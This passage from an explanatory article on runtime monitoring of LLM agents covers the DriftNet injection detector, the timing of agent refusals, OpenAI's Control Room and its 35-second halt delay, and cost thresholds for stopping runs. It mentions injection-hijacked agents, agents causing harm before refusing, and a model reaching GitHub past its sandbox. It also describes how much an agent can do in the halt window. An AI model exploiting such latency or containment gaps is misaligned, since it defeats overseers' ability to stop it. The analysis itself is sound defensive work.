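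These scores are probably much higher than DriftNet would achieve in practice. A single generator produced all the trajectories, none longer than 11 steps, and the data have regularities that real logs would lack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that a lookup based on the identities in each simulated world can tell attacked runs from others with 86% accuracy. They designed some of DriftNet's inputs not to depend on identities, but its text input still contains them.

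DriftNet can't block an action before it runs. Its results are for complete logs, so they don't show how soon it would detect an attack in progress. In a delayed attack, the hijacked action may be the first clear sign that the agent accepted the instruction.

### When agents stop by themselves

An agent can also refuse in the middle of a task without any outside monitor. No published study appears to count such refusals by step number, or to record how many came before or after the harmful action. The earlier results on refusals in long contexts, for example, give only a rate for the whole task.

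Agents with the same refusal rate can differ greatly in the harm they do, depending on when they refuse. Suppose two agents each refuse 60 out of 100 harmful tasks. One always refuses before its first tool call. The other refuses at the tenth step, after it has already caused the harm by sending a file at the eighth. They have the same refusal rate, although the first agent caused harm in 40 tasks and the second in all 100.

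*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by judging a run by what happened. Its tests record every tool call and inspect the final state of files, messages and accounts. An unsafe request, an attempt or a statement of intent doesn't count as harm unless the agent's actions produced the harmful result. The tests covered four widely used agent frameworks, including Codex and Claude Code. When the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the tool results, the average attack success rate reached 93.9%.

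In those tests, the agents' own refusals rarely prevented the harm. The attacks were deliberate and adapted to the agent's replies, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. A final outcome also doesn't show whether the agent objected along the way.

DriftNet's fourth label, for injections that the agent resisted, is closer to what a study of refusals would need. Researchers could mark the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step in each harmful run, record where, if anywhere, the agent declined, and use those records to calculate the hazard of refusal at each step. They would also need to check whether each refusal lasted, since an agent that declines one route may soon try another.

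### Thirty-five seconds

Unless a gate holds each action for approval, the agent keeps working while the monitor decides. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any of the company's research jobs that use a model, including training runs in which the model acts as an agent. The system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), attributes the delay to out-of-date permissions. A monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job asks the model for more output, the software checks its permission and refuses. But that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which can be briefly out of date. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

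An agent that took one second to write a tool call and one second to run it could complete 17 steps in 35 seconds, more than the longest run in DriftNet's benchmark. A single upload at 100 megabits per second would transfer about 440 megabytes in the same 35 seconds, and a command to delete a folder may take less than a second. Refusing further output doesn't by itself end a program the agent has already started, so the upload could continue after the model has stopped.

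The 35 seconds are also only the last part of the reaction time. The number of steps an agent can take after it begins to do harm is roughly

(time to detect + time to review + time to halt) / time per step.

If detection and review took one minute, the agent in this example could take 47 steps before it stopped. Each layer of review between a probe and a human makes the decision more reliable but gives the agent time to take more steps.

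How much damage those steps can do depends on containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts sandboxed environments first among its protections during research, since an agent that can't reach the outside world can't upload anything. A fast halt matters most when containment has failed, as it did when the model found a way to GitHub. The 35-second figure doesn't apply to products, where agents work on users' real files and accounts and OpenAI has separate ways to stop a model.

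Checking each action before the agent takes it avoids the problem but slows every run. A half-second check would add 100 seconds to a 200-step task. One compromise is to hold only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and to let the monitor read the rest as they happen. That works only if the system can tell in advance which actions those are. In the export example, the agent could copy the spreadsheet into a folder that another program publishes automatically, and the system might not recognize that copying it there is hard to undo.

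### False stops and missed ones

How readily a monitor should intervene depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a run is about to cause harm, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of stopping a harmless run. Stopping has the lower expected cost when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L).

If the harm would be four times as bad as a false stop, the monitor should stop the agent when the probability of harm is above 20%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The same level of suspicion can therefore justify stopping a bulk deletion but not a file read.

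Because harmful runs are rare, the most cautious monitor isn't always the best choice, even when the harm would be severe. In Gu and colleagues' tests, ShieldAgent's miss rate on harmful runs was 17 percentage points lower than the larger StepSafe model's, but its rate of interrupting harmless runs was 40 points higher. If half of all runs were harmful, ShieldAgent would be the better choice if missing a harmful run were more than about 2.4 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a miss would have to be about 2,400 times as bad.

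False alarm rates would be lower in ordinary use, since the harmless runs in benchmarks are chosen to resemble harmful ones. Longer tasks would raise the rate per run, because false alarms accumulate over many checks.

A false stop does less harm if the agent can recover from it. StepGuard misjudged 21.6% of the safe examples in tests on recorded data, yet the working agent's success rate fell by only 2.8 points on the two injection benchmarks. The tests used different material, but part of the explanation may be that an agent can often finish a task another way when a guard blocks one call. Ending the whole run is more disruptive and isn't always safe. For example, an agent moving records between two systems may have deleted them from the first but not yet written them to the second.

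OpenAI has accepted widespread false stops when its safeguard fails. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the research jobs it covers until the system is working again, according to 凤凰网. This halts harmless work along with any harmful run. Research jobs can usually wait, but the same rule would be harder to accept for an agent that runs a hospital's appointment system.

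Monitoring also uses computing power, even when it stops nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded system needs about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. The system covers all use of Astra, as well as training and tests with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above.

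When a monitor is unsure, asking the user disrupts the work less than stopping the agent, provided that the questions are rare enough for people to read them. At the larger StepSafe model's false-alarm rate, someone who gave an agent 20 harmless tasks a day would face about five needless interruptions. A monitor that asks too often would bring back the approval fatigue that Claude Code's classifier was meant to fix.
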